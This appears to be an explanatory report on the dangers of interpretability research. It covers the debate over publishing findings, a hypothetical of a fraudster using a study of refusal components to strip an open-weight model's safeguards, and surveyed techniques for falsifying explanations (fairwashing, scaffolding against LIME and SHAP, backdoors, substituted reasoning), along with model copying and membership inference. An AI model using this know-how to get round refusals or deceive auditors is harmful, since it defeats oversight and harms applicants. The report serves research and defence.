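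Defenders gain least from interpretability findings when they can't act on them. A company can repair a model on its own servers, but nobody can centrally repair the downloaded copies of an open-weight model. However, anyone who has such a copy also has other ways to attack it, so attackers need the findings least there. Attackers may have fewer alternatives against a closed model, but they can do less with the findings, and the company can respond. Attackers therefore seldom need the findings in cases where defenders can't act on them. An exception may be an attack that works on many closed models and that their developers have not yet fixed. This supports withholding some findings for a time, but gives little support to closing the field.

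A general ban would also be hard to enforce. According to Kaffee and colleagues, Marchant and Pope objected in 2009 to forbidding areas of science because international agreements are rare, laws go out of date, and nobody can reliably predict which discoveries will prove harmful. They prefer to prohibit the misuse, and they want any limits on publication to come from the researchers' own community.

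### The 2023 debate about acceleration

*Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, asks a similar question about acceleration, with developers of more capable models in place of attackers and safety researchers in place of defenders. The post recommends differential publishing, in which researchers publish their work widely unless it might advance capabilities, in which case they first show it to a few trusted people. It also collects the opinions of five researchers.

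They largely agree that most progress in AI has come from broad insights and trial and error. According to the post, interpreting particular networks has produced very few gains, apart from two cases. One commenter adds Hyena, a model architecture, as an example of a design inspired by published work on a model's circuits. They disagree about what will happen if interpretability succeeds. The post suggests that tools that are more useful for safety are probably also more useful for building stronger models. If so, the lack of acceleration so far may only reflect how poor the tools are.

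Lucius, one of the five, takes this furthest. He thinks safety requires understanding a language model well enough to write one by hand that is roughly as good as GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. He expects such understanding to carry a high risk of massive capability gains, so he wants researchers to set up confidentiality agreements before they need them. Stephen Casper replies in effect that many techniques that make a network easier to interpret also make it perform worse. He would often avoid work that is too dangerous to publish. Neel Nanda thinks that researchers should consider whether a result would directly help someone build a stronger model, but that trying to trace every indirect effect would paralyse the field.

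Soares (2023), in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, supported interpretability research and expected that some of it would have to become private. He guessed that the field was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities, but he expected it to find them before it had made AI safe. He accepted that secrecy would slow the field's growth. He preferred a network across organisations whose members would share results freely with each other and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. A reader replied that interpretability also produces software, which improves because thousands of people use it and fix its faults, so secrecy would do much more harm than if the field were waiting for a single theoretical insight.

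Both sides of the debate over publishing interpretability research point out that far more people work on capabilities than on interpretability. One commenter concludes that publishing helps safety, because even a small contribution makes a big difference to a small field. Another concludes that it does harm, because more people are ready to use the result to advance capabilities.

This dispute depends on how much a publication speeds up each field, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100 safety researchers need 10 more years at their present pace to learn how to control a dangerous kind of AI, which 10,000 capability researchers will build in 8. A publication gives each safety researcher the equivalent of 20 extra working days in a 250-day year, and each capability researcher 1 extra day. The capability researchers gain five times as many days in total (10,000 against 2,000), but safety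 research becomes 8% faster and capability research only 0.4% faster. The safety work now takes about 9.3 years and the dangerous AI still arrives after almost 8, so the period when it exists and nobody knows how to control it shrinks from 2 years to about 1.3. Publication would lengthen that period only if it sped up capability research by more than about 10%.

The outcome depends on how much faster each group works, not just on their relative size, and the debate includes almost no measurements of these speedups. One commenter guesses, without giving data, that publication norms could change the speed of capability research by something like 10%, which in the example is about the point where the benefit disappears.

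The conditions Soares described do not seem to exist yet. Barez and colleagues still find in 2026 that most methods scale poorly, and that applying one technique to a model of 9 billion parameters can already take thousands of hours of computing on specialised chips. If tools can't yet analyse the largest models in detail, they are unlikely to be a main source of ideas for improving those models.

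### How large the added danger is

There is little evidence on how large the danger is from either attacks or acceleration. For attacks, a useful experiment would give two equally skilled teams the same model, show only one of them a published finding, and compare how often each team gets past the safeguards. Shi and colleagues and Barez and colleagues both use examples to discuss adversarial risk, without measuring it in this way. For acceleration, the best evidence in the 2023 debate is the short list of cases.

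In 2022, Kaffee and colleagues asked people working in natural language processing to rate how vulnerable their own tasks were to misuse, on a scale from 1 to 5. Interpretability averaged 3.0, compared with 4.3 for applications and 2.7 for text mining, the lowest area listed. The survey had 48 complete responses, and the team included any area with at least three answers, so small differences mean little. Respondents associated interpretability with manipulation and "ethics washing" (making questionable work look ethical), but not with attacks on safeguards.

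The checklist that the team built from the survey has a similar gap. Its four questions about misuse cover whether others could use an artefact for surveillance, military purposes, oppression or manipulation. The team left out ethics washing as too specific to certain areas. The checklist also has no question about defeating an AI system's safeguards, so someone could answer no to all four questions and still publish a guide that helps attackers do this.

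Research papers often include another checklist, with a question about safeguards for releasing data or models that have a high risk of misuse. *ScopeSAE* (2026), a paper on finding interpretable features in models, answers that the question doesn't apply because it releases only research code. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) answers no because it creates no new model or body of text and its data are unlikely to be misused. Both answers are reasonable, but the question covers only datasets and models, not insights in the paper that could help an attacker.

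Researchers who recognise a danger often do little about it. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) reviews 54 papers on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks and finds that 57% acknowledge dual use, while 15% report countermeasures. Of the 31 papers that acknowledge dual use, 77% report no concrete countermeasure. These percentages may not apply to interpretability research, because the reviewed papers study attacks deliberately, but they show that a statement about dual use is poor evidence that anyone has reduced the risk.

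### A published study of refusal

Suppose researchers publish a study that identifies the components that make an open-weight model refuse dangerous requests. A bank builds its customer chatbot on this model, and the chatbot refuses to help forge payslips. After each update, the bank's engineers use the study to check that the refusal mechanism still works. A fraudster uses the same study to obtain forged payslips from his own copy of the model.

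The fraudster's attack on the model falls under misuse in the catalogue, under both dual use and adversarial attacks in *Large Language Model Safety*, and under adversarial risk in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. In the MIT repository, the attack would fall under subdomain 2.2, as the entry on misuse does, and the forgery that follows would fall under fraud in domain 4. The acceleration category hardly applies, because knowing how a model refuses a request does little to make the model more capable.

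The engineers' use can also go wrong. If the study missed some of the components involved and the engineers rely on it to declare the chatbot safe, Barez and colleagues would call this an epistemic risk. If the check works at first but stops working without anyone noticing when customers write in a different style, this is an operational risk. A coder who classified the whole case as an attack would miss both risks.

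Intent is the hardest part to code. The fraudster's act is plainly intentional, but if the coder treats the study itself as the risk, the answer depends on what the researchers expected. The MIT repository's code for intent doesn't require malice, so researchers who foresaw some fraud but published anyway to improve defences could receive the same code as the fraudster. It is better to code the attack as the risk and record the study separately as a contributing factor, so that readers can see that the two groups made different decisions for different reasons.

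The researchers could also have published less. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* suggests limiting public reports to aggregate results, broad categories of attack and sanitised examples, with further release depending on how severe the weakness is, how widely it applies and whether anyone can repair it. The researchers could then report that refusal depends on a few components without identifying them. This would make the fraudster's work harder, but the bank's engineers would also lack the details they need for their check. The researchers could share those details privately with the developer and with companies that use the model, but they might miss smaller companies they don't know about. Waiting to publish until the developer fixes the weakness would protect users of the next version, but the copy the fraudster already has would still be vulnerable.

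## Explanations falsified by attackers or by a model's owner

The fraudster who attacked the bank's chatbot relied on an accurate explanation of how its model refuses requests. Other people do harm by falsifying explanations. Outsiders can usually do this only by changing the model's input, but the model's owner can change the model, the program that explains it, or the explanation itself before anyone else sees it.

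An explanation is falsified when someone deliberately makes it misreport what produced the output. Explanations can also be wrong without any tampering, either because the method is faulty or because a language model leaves the deciding factor out of its reasoning. An applicant who reads the explanation can't tell which of these happened. The remedies differ, however, since a faulty method needs to be replaced, while preventing falsification requires safeguards against the people who would do it.

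### What changes and what stays the same

Noppel and Wressnegger's *SoK* classifies attacks on explanations mainly by whether the attacker changes the model's prediction, the explanation or both. Suppose the bank uses a neural network to check scanned payslips for forgery, and a clerk looks at a heat map of the parts of the scan that most influenced its prediction.

| Attack class | Prediction | Explanation | Example |
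|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction-preserving | Same | Altered | A genuine payslip still passes, but the heat map highlights an empty corner |
| Explanation-preserving | Altered | Same | A forged payslip passes, and the heat map looks as it did before the attack |
| Dual | Altered | Altered | A forged payslip passes, and the heat map points away from the forged figure |

A clerk who watches for strange heat maps might notice the empty corner but could not detect an explanation-preserving attack this way. Noppel and Wressnegger also ask how much control the attacker has over the false explanation. A targeted attack produces one particular explanation, while an untargeted attack produces any explanation far from the true one. Other attacks fall between these two because their target depends on the input, as when the attacker swaps the important and unimportant regions of each image.

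*Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) surveys more than 50 papers and describes the ten most common attacks in terms of what the attacker changes.

| What changes | Attacks |
|---|---|
| Data | A slight change to the input; a biased choice of the data used to compute the explanation |
| Data and model | Poisoned training data; three kinds of backdoor |
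| Model | Retraining to alter explanations; a substitute model that deceives an explanation method; a substitute model that deceives a fairness measure |
| Explanation | A misleading explanation that still predicts the model's outputs well |

A backdoor is a hidden response that an attacker builds into a model and later triggers with a special pattern in the input. In an experiment that Baniecki and Biecek describe, a network labelled a photograph "otter" with or without a sticker, but the sticker completely changed the heat map. A trigger can alter the explanation, the prediction or both, and these three kinds of backdoor correspond to Noppel and Wressnegger's three classes.

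The two schemes sometimes classify the same attack differently. In the best-known form of fairwashing, the owner keeps using the original model for every decision but shows the auditor a different model. Baniecki and Biecek classify this as a change to the model, whereas Noppel and Wressnegger classify it as a manipulation of the whole system. Either classification is defensible, but the difference matters when comparing counts from the two surveys.

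### Moving a heat map without changing the output

The simplest heat map shows the gradient, which measures for each pixel how much the model's output would change if that pixel changed slightly. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can turn such a map into almost any other picture. Let x be the original image, g(x) the network's output and h(x) the heat map. The attacker chooses a target map hᵗ and looks for an altered image x′ that makes the following sum as small as possible:

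‖h(x′) − hᵗ‖² + γ ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

The left term measures how far the new heat map is from the target, and the right term measures how much the output has changed. The number γ sets the weight of the output term relative to the heat map term. A computer then adjusts the pixels in many small steps, each lowering the sum. The formula has no term for how much the image changes, but the altered images were very similar to the originals.

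Common image networks compute functions made of flat pieces that meet at sharp edges. The gradient is constant within each piece, so small changes to the image don't show which way the search should go. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore ran the search on a copy of the network with the edges rounded, then tested the finished image on the original network.

They tried the attack on 100 randomly chosen images for each of six explanation methods. In one example, the attack gave a photograph of a dog the heat map of a cat. In another, the heat map spelled out a message that the explanation had been manipulated. The network's classification stayed the same in every case, and its class probabilities typically changed by about a thousandth. The attack gave comparable results on three other network designs and worked on a second collection of images.

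The paper attributes this to the curvature of the model. The network's output is like altitude on a hillside, and its gradient is like the direction of steepest climb. Someone walking along a contour line stays at the same altitude, but the direction of steepest climb turns as the line bends. Walking 10 metres along a circular contour turns that direction by about half a degree if the contour's radius is 1,000 metres, but by about 115 degrees if the radius is 5 metres. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that the change in a normalised gradient map is at most the largest curvature times the distance travelled along the contour.

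The bank's loan formula is linear, with the same weights for every applicant, so slightly changing an application can't alter a gradient explanation of it. The attack threatens nonlinear models, which most need explaining.

One defence is to reduce this curvature by computing the heat map on a smoothed copy of the network. In the experiments, this recovered the original maps and made new attacks aimed directly at the smoothed map considerably harder. It needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network. SmoothGrad, an older method that averages the maps of many noisy copies of an image, gives similar protection but typically needs 10 to 50 such passes. Smoothing helped with all six explanation methods, though the proof covers only gradient maps. However, the smoothed map describes a slightly different network from the one that made the decision.

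The attacker in these experiments could use the network's internals to calculate each step, but Baniecki and Biecek report later methods that need only its outputs. A more basic limit is that these attacks are useful only to someone who gains from a false heat map attached to a correct answer. Someone forging payslips would care more about the prediction than the map, but Dombrowski and colleagues mention a doctor who relies on the map when deciding on treatment.

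### Fairwashing

The owner of an unfair model has a reason to want an explanation that makes it look fair. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) imagine a company that fears an audit or must answer a group's complaints about its decisions. The company looks for a simple set of rules that makes nearly the same decisions as its real model but treats different groups more equally, and presents these rules as the explanation.

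Their program, LaundryML, searches for short lists of if-then rules that minimise

(1 − β) × disagreement + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules

Disagreement is the share of people for whom the rules and the real model give different answers. Unfairness is the gap between the groups' rates of favourable predictions. If the bank accepts 57% of other applicants but 40% of group members, its unfairness is 0.17. A higher β produces rules that look fairer but match the model less closely. The program produces 50 lists at a time, and the company can pick the one it prefers.

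Aïvodji and colleagues tested this on models that used US census records to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year and Florida criminal records to predict who will reoffend. The sensitive attributes were gender and race. They chose the list that agreed with the model most often among those that were at most half as unfair as the model.

| | Census records | Criminal records |
|---|---|---|
| Unfairness of the real model | 0.13 | 0.17 |
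| Unfairness of the rules | 0.058 | 0.080 |
| Agreement between rules and model | 90.8% | 74.8% |
| Importance rank of the sensitive attribute in the model | 2nd | 5th |
| Importance rank of the sensitive attribute in the rules | Last | 13th |

An agreement of 74.8% means the rules get about one decision in four wrong. The people who received those decisions could notice the mismatch by comparing the published rules with their own results, but this wouldn't prove that the rules were falsified, because an honest simplification also makes mistakes.

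A company that answers complaints one at a time can avoid this problem by finding separate rules for each person. The team tried this for 2,634 women in the census data whom the model had rejected and whose closest neighbours in the data showed a clear gender gap. For each woman, LaundryML found rules that gave the same rejection and had an unfairness of zero among those neighbours. In the loan case, the bank could tell the refused applicant that it turns down anyone with an income below 45 and a debt above 18. Her refusal fits this rule, and she can't see the other decisions that don't.

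The false rules may also work beyond the complaint that prompted them. Early tests suggested that they fitted new people slightly less well, which might have helped an auditor detect them. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found that such rules can still rationalise later decisions about people outside the original group, and that they transfer to other models. They conclude that detection will be difficult in practice.

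False explanations seem to mislead people. Baniecki and Biecek describe a user study in which misleading but accurate-looking rules considerably affected how people judged a model. Trust fell when the explanation mentioned race or gender and rose when it mentioned features relevant to the subject. In another study, 140 participants gave 3,500 answers about whether a model had judged film reviews correctly, and manipulated explanations deceived many of the participants.

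### Deceiving LIME and SHAP

An auditor who distrusts the owner's explanation can compute one herself. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that the owner can deceive her even then. The artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP send to a model often look unlike any real case, because they mix real values with noise or with values from elsewhere. The owner can therefore train a detector to recognise them and give them different treatment:

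- If the input looks real, the biased model answers.
- If the input looks artificial, a harmless model answers.

The auditor receives an explanation that mostly describes a harmless model, while a biased model is used on real applicants. Slack and colleagues call this arrangement a scaffolding.

The loan formula shows how far it can go. Suppose the auditor's SHAP program replaces missing values with those of the average applicant, whose income is 50, debt 15 and group value 0.3. The bank answers artificial applications with a substitute formula that ignores group membership:

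score = 0.9 × income − 1.4 × debt − 14

This gives 10 for the average applicant and −6 for the refused applicant, as the real formula does. A crude detector could look for the group value of 0.3, which no real person has. It would miss an artificial application with average income and debt and a group value of 1, because that application looks real. A better detector would catch all the mixtures.

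| Who answers the auditor | Income | Debt | Group | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real formula alone | −5 | −4 | −7 | −16 |
| Scaffolding with the crude detector | −7 | −5.5 | −3.5 | −16 |
| Scaffolding with the better detector | −9 | −7 | 0 | −16 |

The last row is the same false explanation that the bank could have sent the applicant, but here the auditor calculated it herself with a correct copy of SHAP. Every row passes the sum check.

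The same check does limit the deception in other cases. For an applicant outside the group with the same income and debt, the real formula gives a score of 4 and the substitute gives −6. SHAP's attributions must add up to the actual output, so the program divides the missing 10 points equally among the three features. Group membership gets 3.3, close to the 3 that an unfalsified explanation would show. An auditor who examined only refused members would see no sign of group membership in the results, but one who also examined accepted applicants would.

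Slack and colleagues say SHAP resisted their attack better than LIME because of the sum rule. They built classifiers that used only race or gender, then tried to hide this with one or two decoy features. Their data covered 1,000 German loan applicants, 1,994 US communities with their crime rates, and 6,172 Florida defendants with scores from COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending.

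| Data | LIME, one decoy | SHAP, one decoy | SHAP, two decoys | Agreement with the biased model (SHAP attack) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 67% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 71% | 75% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% | Not tested | 80% |

The three middle columns show how often the attack removed the sensitive feature from first place. The last column shows how often the disguised classifier's predictions matched those of the biased one. In the attack on SHAP using the crime data, the predictions differed in a quarter of the test cases, presumably because the detector misclassified real communities as artificial. The perfect score in that row is therefore less impressive, since the disguise also removed some of the bias it was supposed to hide. In the attack on LIME, the predictions matched in every test case on all three datasets.

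Real data fill only a small part of the space of possible inputs. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) shows mathematically that an owner can change a model's behavior in the rest of that space without affecting any real decision. Suppose everyone in the group lives in district 1 and everyone else in district 0. The bank could replace "−10 × group" in its formula with "10 × group − 20 × district". All real applicants would keep their scores, because their group and district values are always equal. But a gradient explanation would now show that belonging to the group raises the score by 10 points.

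### Explanations that are true but chosen to mislead

Some owners can mislead people without making a false statement. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a bank that prefers one demographic group. The bank could tell a refused applicant that she would have got the loan if she belonged to a different group, but it tells her instead that she would have got it with twice her income. In the loan case, this is true, because an income of 80 thousand would give the refused applicant a score of 14. But it is unhelpful, because 12 thousand more would have been enough. It also hides the bank's preference for one group, which she would want to contest.

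The paper traces this risk to the disagreement problem, in which different explanation methods often give different accounts of the same decision. A model's owner can try several methods and publish the most convenient explanation, for example to make an unfair model look fair (fairwashing) or to avoid blame.

The bank can also manipulate the explanation through its choice of comparison data, because SHAP's attributions depend on whom it compares the applicant with. If the bank chooses a sample in which nine in ten people belong to the group, the refused applicant's attribution for group membership shrinks from −7 to −1. The model and the method are unchanged, and the attributions still add up to the difference between her score and the sample average, since she scores 10 points below the average of 4. Baniecki and Biecek count this as data poisoning.

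Whether these cases count as falsification depends on what the owner claims. A bank that says "with an income of 80 you would have been accepted" states a fact, but if it presents that fact as the reason for the refusal, it misreports what produced the output. The biased sample is easier to judge because anyone who calls it representative makes a false statement.

### Defences

Who can use a defence depends on who is attacking. Smoothing protects a hospital against someone who tampers with its images, because the hospital runs the explanation program and wants a correct answer. It does not protect an applicant from a bank that falsifies its own explanations, because the bank runs the program.

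The hospital can also average the heat maps from several explanation methods. An attack usually targets one method, so the average stays closer to the original. According to Noppel and Wressnegger, attacks generally don't transfer between methods, except to some degree within the same family or when the attacker tries to make them transfer.

Auditors need artificial inputs that look real to counter scaffolding. Baniecki and Biecek list several ways to produce them, such as sampling only from the neighbourhood of real cases or discarding mixtures that an anomaly detector flags. In tests, these methods revealed at least part of the hidden bias. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes another defence against this attack. Auditors can also skip attributions and return to testing pairs of applications that differ only in group membership. If the pairs look real, the scaffolding has to apply the real formula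 to them, since otherwise it would also treat real applicants fairly.

This works only if the auditor can submit applications that the bank can't distinguish from real ones, and if the bank doesn't control everything she sees. Baniecki and Biecek report on a study of companies that explain decisions remotely. The study found that, in theory, asking for more explanations can't stop a company from hiding its reasons. In its experiments, catching the company took an impractically large number of queries. Access to the model itself, under supervision that the bank doesn't control, would help the auditor more than a better explanation method.

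A defence against one attack can also help another. Noppel and Wressnegger point out that most defences try to keep explanations stable when the input changes slightly. This hinders an attacker who wants to alter the explanation, but helps one who wants to alter the prediction while the explanation stays the same. Requiring the explanation to change visibly whenever the prediction changes would instead help an attacker who wants to disturb both. Defenders therefore have to decide which attack they expect.

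In 2023 Baniecki and Biecek found no clear defence against backdoors, poisoned data or attacks on explanations of language models. No one had yet made a field-wide study of attackers who adapt to a defence, although Dombrowski and colleagues had tested smoothing against such attackers.

### A new test of six attacks

Mia and Pritom (2025), in *Explainable but Vulnerable*, repeated six published attacks using up to four kinds of model and four cybersecurity datasets, which covered phishing, malware, network intrusions and fraudulent shops. In each dataset, they chose a feature to hide, such as whether a website uses an encrypted connection.

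| Attack | What the attacker changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Output shuffling | The model's scores, by swapping neighbouring cases | Hid the feature, but stronger swapping exposed it |
| Scaffolding | The model's answers to artificial inputs | Hid the feature with every dataset and model |
| Makrut | The model's weights | Worked on all datasets, with a loss of accuracy on one |
| Biased sampling | The comparison data | Changed the feature's importance, most clearly with two of four SHAP programs |
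| Data poisoning | Input values | Hardly changed the order of the features |
| Black-box attack | Input values | Succeeded in 8% of trials on one dataset and never on the others |

The four attacks that worked are all forms of fairwashing, and each requires control over the model or the data behind the explanation. The two that failed are the ones Mia and Pritom think anyone could attempt. This supports the distinction between outsiders and owners, at least for data in tables. An attacker can spread faint noise over thousands of pixels in an image, but a table has few entries, and a small change can make one of them absurd. For example, the black-box attack in this test changed the length of a web address to a number with decimals.

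The failure of the black-box attack calls for some caution, because Mia and Pritom had to rebuild it from its description and tried it on only 50 cases per dataset. Its inventors had reported success rates of at least 97.5% on a set of malware but published no code. The successful attacks show that an owner can hide a feature, but the feature in these tests was an encrypted connection, which is not a protected characteristic, so they don't show that anyone has hidden discrimination this way in a working system. Mia and Pritom found reliable defences for only two of the six attacks, scaffolding and biased sampling.

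### Do the results carry over to language models?

Most of this evidence comes from models that classify images or rows in a table. Baniecki and Biecek list one attack on explanations of language models. It altered the wording of reviews and news items to disturb LIME and a gradient-based method, and it targeted small models that only classify text. In October 2025, Mia and Pritom still named explanations from large language models as a subject for future research.

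The attack on heat maps is the least likely to transfer unchanged to language models. Text has no equivalent of noise too faint to see, since an attacker has to replace whole words or characters, which a reader may notice. Scaffolding should transfer more easily because it doesn't depend on the kind of model. If an auditor tests a language model by deleting words from loan applications, the owner can detect the broken sentences and answer them differently. This prediction is based on how scaffolding works, and these experiments don't confirm it.

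Falsifying a chain of thought requires less skill than any of these attacks. The bank could have a second model write a respectable justification for each decision and send that to the applicant instead of the original reasoning. Noppel and Wressnegger would call this system manipulation. They observe that it can leave predictions unchanged, because the original model still makes them. The applicant could not tell from the text that it had been substituted, and no smoothing or sampling method would help her. She would need someone with access to the bank's records to compare the two texts.

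### Sorting by mechanism, intent or victim

The MIT repository classifies attacks on explanations under 2.2, which covers security vulnerabilities, and biases that explanations fail to reflect under 1.1, which covers discrimination. Yet the same technique can produce both. It minimises a sum with one term for the explanation and one for the output. Dombrowski and colleagues do this by changing pixels. The Makrut attack instead changes a model's weights, with one term keeping the decisions correct and the other moving the LIME explanation towards a chosen target. Someone classifying these cases would choose 2.2 if a stranger wanted to confuse a doctor, but would probably choose 1.1 if a bank wanted to hide the effect of group membership.

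A security engineer would prefer to sort by mechanism because the mechanism determines the defence. Sorting this way also doesn't require the coder to guess anyone's intent. But the mechanism is often unknown. A journalist may prove that a bank's explanations are false without discovering whether the bank retrained the model, chose a biased sample or typed in different numbers. Specialists who know the mechanism can also describe it differently, as the two surveys do with fairwashing.

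Although intent matters to a court separating fraud from accident, it is a poor basis for classification because the same false explanation can arise without any wish to deceive. For example, some developers train image models to produce heat maps that highlight what people consider important, such as the animal and not the grass behind it. Noppel and Wressnegger warn that this is so similar to model manipulation that a developer may be forging explanations without meaning to. The model may still rely on the grass and have learned only to produce a better-looking map. A coder who looked only for intent to deceive would omit this case, although the user is just as misinformed.

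The argument for sorting by victim is that a taxonomy of harms should record who suffers. Under 2.2 the victim is normally whoever runs or relies on the system, whereas in fairwashing the bank runs the system and the applicants suffer. However, one act can have several victims. The bank's false explanation deceives the auditor, harms the refused applicant and puts honest competitors at a disadvantage. Some of these victims may not be identified for years.

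It is better to choose between the categories by asking whether the person who falsified the explanation controls the system. Coders can usually answer this without knowing the technique or the motive, and they can then tell who can be trusted to run a defence. If an outsider did it, the case belongs in 2.2. If the owner did it, the false explanation fits 7.4 (lack of transparency or interpretability) better than 1.1, and the coder should record any discrimination it conceals as a separate risk. The bank might falsify explanations to hide that it buys applicants' location data, without treating any group worse than another, and it would be wrong to file that case under discrimination.

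An employee who secretly retrains the bank's model is a case between an outside attacker and the model's owner. Suppose he wants to keep members of the group from borrowing and makes the attributions hide the change, so the bank unknowingly deceives its applicants. The tampering belongs in 2.2 because he has access to the model but no authority to change it, which makes the bank a victim too. If the bank discovers the change and keeps sending out the false explanations, the coder should add a second record under 7.4, with the bank as the responsible party.

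## Private data and model details revealed by explanations

A true explanation can also do harm. It contains information about the model that made the decision, and sometimes about the people whose data trained that model. If it reveals something that the model's owner or those people had good reason to keep private, the harm is a loss of confidentiality. By contrast, the bank's false attributions of −9, −7 and 0 reveal nothing about its real formula. Someone who knew the bank's averages and worked backwards from those attributions would arrive at the substitute formula instead.

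None of the six entries that Gipiškis and colleagues list under interpretability covers explanations that leak private data or model details. Their entry on misuse comes closest, because it mentions attackers who know a model's internals, but those attackers want to make the model misbehave. *A View on Vulnerabilites*, a 2025 survey by Pachl, Langer and colleagues, does include privacy breaches. It places them among attacks that use explanations against AI systems, which it separates from attacks on the explanations themselves.

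The MIT AI Risk Initiative has two subdomains that could apply. Subdomain 2.1 covers AI systems that leak or infer sensitive information. Its definition includes the loss of confidential intellectual property, so it fits both training records and model details. Subdomain 2.2 covers the security vulnerabilities through which someone could obtain such information, and its definition also mentions privacy breaches.

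Subdomain 2.1 is the better choice because the loss can occur without an attack. Suppose the bank explains a refusal by showing the applicant the three most similar people it has refused before. She can read their incomes and debts even though the program worked as the bank intended. If a fraudster copies the bank's model and uses the copy to design applications that get past the real one, that use of the copy belongs in 2.2.

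### Copying a model from its explanations

For every applicant, the gradient of the loan formula is 0.5 for income, −0.8 for debt and −10 for group. These values are the formula's weights, so a bank that sends an applicant the gradient as her explanation reveals all three. If the bank also tells her the score, she can work out the formula's constant. Her weighted figures add up to 20 − 16 − 10 = −6, which equals her score, so the constant is 0 and she has the whole formula.

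She could also get it from scores alone, but there are four unknowns, so she would need four suitable applications:

| Income | Debt | Group | Score | What the change from the top row reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 1 | −6 | |
| 41 | 20 | 1 | −5.5 | Income has a weight of 0.5 |
| 40 | 21 | 1 | −6.8 | Debt has a weight of −0.8 |
| 40 | 20 | 0 | 4 | Group has a weight of −10 |

Recovering the weights from SHAP attributions takes two explanations, because each attribution is an unknown weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and an unknown average. Suppose a non-member with an income of 50 and a debt of 10 receives attributions of 0 for income, 4 for debt and 3 for group membership. Her income is 10 higher than the refused applicant's and its attribution is 5 higher, so the weight on income is 5/10, or 0.5. The same calculation gives the other weights. The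 two women can then work out the averages, including the share of applicants who belong to the group, which is three in ten and which the bank may never have published.

Even advice on how to get the loan reveals details of the model. The refused applicant would reach a score of 0 with 7.5 thousand less debt or 12 thousand more income, so each thousand of debt counts as much as 1.6 thousand of income. Researchers call such statements counterfactual explanations, and each one gives a point on or near the boundary between refusal and acceptance. *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) describes an existing way to copy a model by training a substitute on these points as if they were ordinary cases. This can misplace the boundary when all the explanations come from one side of it, as when a bank explains only its refusals. The paper reduces the error by using the points'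 closeness to the boundary. It describes such copying as a serious concern for companies that charge per query.

Neural networks are harder to copy, but gradients make copying them easier too. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) analyses networks with a single hidden layer. The gradient of such a network changes only at the edges between its flat pieces. An attacker can therefore search along a straight line through the inputs, repeatedly halving an interval in which the gradient changes until it contains only one edge. The difference between the gradients on either side of that edge gives the weights of one hidden unit, except for their sign, and solving a set of equations gives the signs. The number of queries grows roughly in proportion to h log h, where h is the number of hidden units, and doesn't depend on the number of input features.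 With outputs alone, it grows at least in proportion to h times the number of features.

The team also tested a simpler method on larger networks, training a copy to match both the outputs and the gradients of the original.

| Task | Network | Queries with gradients | Queries with outputs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | One layer | 1 | 784 |
| Handwritten digits | Convolutional | 10 | 1,000 |
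| Small photographs | Convolutional | 100 | 10,000 |

For two larger networks trained on photographs, gradients reduced the number of queries needed only about tenfold. Gradients helped even when the attacker had no suitable images and sent random noise instead. With noise, ten gradient queries produced a digit classifier with 84% accuracy, while 10,000 ordinary queries produced one with 71%.

These comparisons count queries without accounting for how much information each answer contains. A gradient for a digit image contains 784 numbers, one per pixel, and an attacker who sees only outputs can estimate it by changing one pixel at a time. So explanations mostly reduce the number of queries an existing attack needs. That matters little if queries are free and unlimited, but a lot if each one costs money or a company monitors for customers who send thousands.

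### How an explanation can show who was in the training data

The mere presence of a record in a training set can be sensitive, for example if a hospital trained its model only on patients with a particular disease. In a membership inference attack, someone who already has a person's record tries to find out whether it was in the training set.

Training tends to make a model confident about the examples it learns from, which pushes the decision boundary away from them. Far from the boundary, small changes to the input hardly affect the output, so the numbers in a gradient explanation are small. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) describes an attack based on this. The attacker adds up the squared differences between an explanation's numbers and their mean, and guesses that a record was in the training data if the sum falls below a threshold.

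Suppose the bank uses a neural network, whose gradients are 0.1, −0.2 and 0.1 for one person and 0.8, −1.3 and 0.5 for another. Both sets have a mean of 0, and their squared deviations from it add up to 0.06 and 2.58. With a threshold of 1, the attacker would guess that only the person with the smaller sum was in the training data. This attack could not work on the loan formula, because the formula's gradient is the same for everybody.

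Shokri and his co-authors tested the attack on six datasets. They trained four models on samples from each dataset and repeated this 25 times, for 100 attacks per dataset. Half the records in each test came from the model's training data, so random guessing would be right half the time.

| Data | Features | Model accuracy, training data | Model accuracy, new data | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping histories | 600 | 100% | 75% | Worked |
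| Texas hospital stays | 6,170 | 98% | 52% | Worked |
| Photographs, 100 classes | 3,072 | 97% | 29% | Ineffective |
| Photographs, 10 classes | 3,072 | 93% | 53% | Ineffective |
| Diabetic patients | 127 | 64% | 61% | No better than guessing |
| US census | 24 | 85% | 85% | No better than guessing |

The attack failed on the two datasets where the models did about as well on new data as on their training data. On photographs, gradients varied too much from one image to the next for the attack to work. In tests on artificial data with fewer than about 100 features, gradient size was almost unrelated to membership. A bank whose model uses a few dozen features and has not memorised its customers therefore faces little risk from this particular attack.

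Where the attack worked, its accuracy was at most 60%, according to *On the antagonism of explainability and privacy* (Müssener, Suntaxi and colleagues, 2026). It gave no further advantage to an attacker who could already calculate the model's error on each record. Shokri and colleagues did no better than guessing with LIME or SmoothGrad. However, their LIME test was small, and the gradient attack also failed on one of the two datasets in that test.

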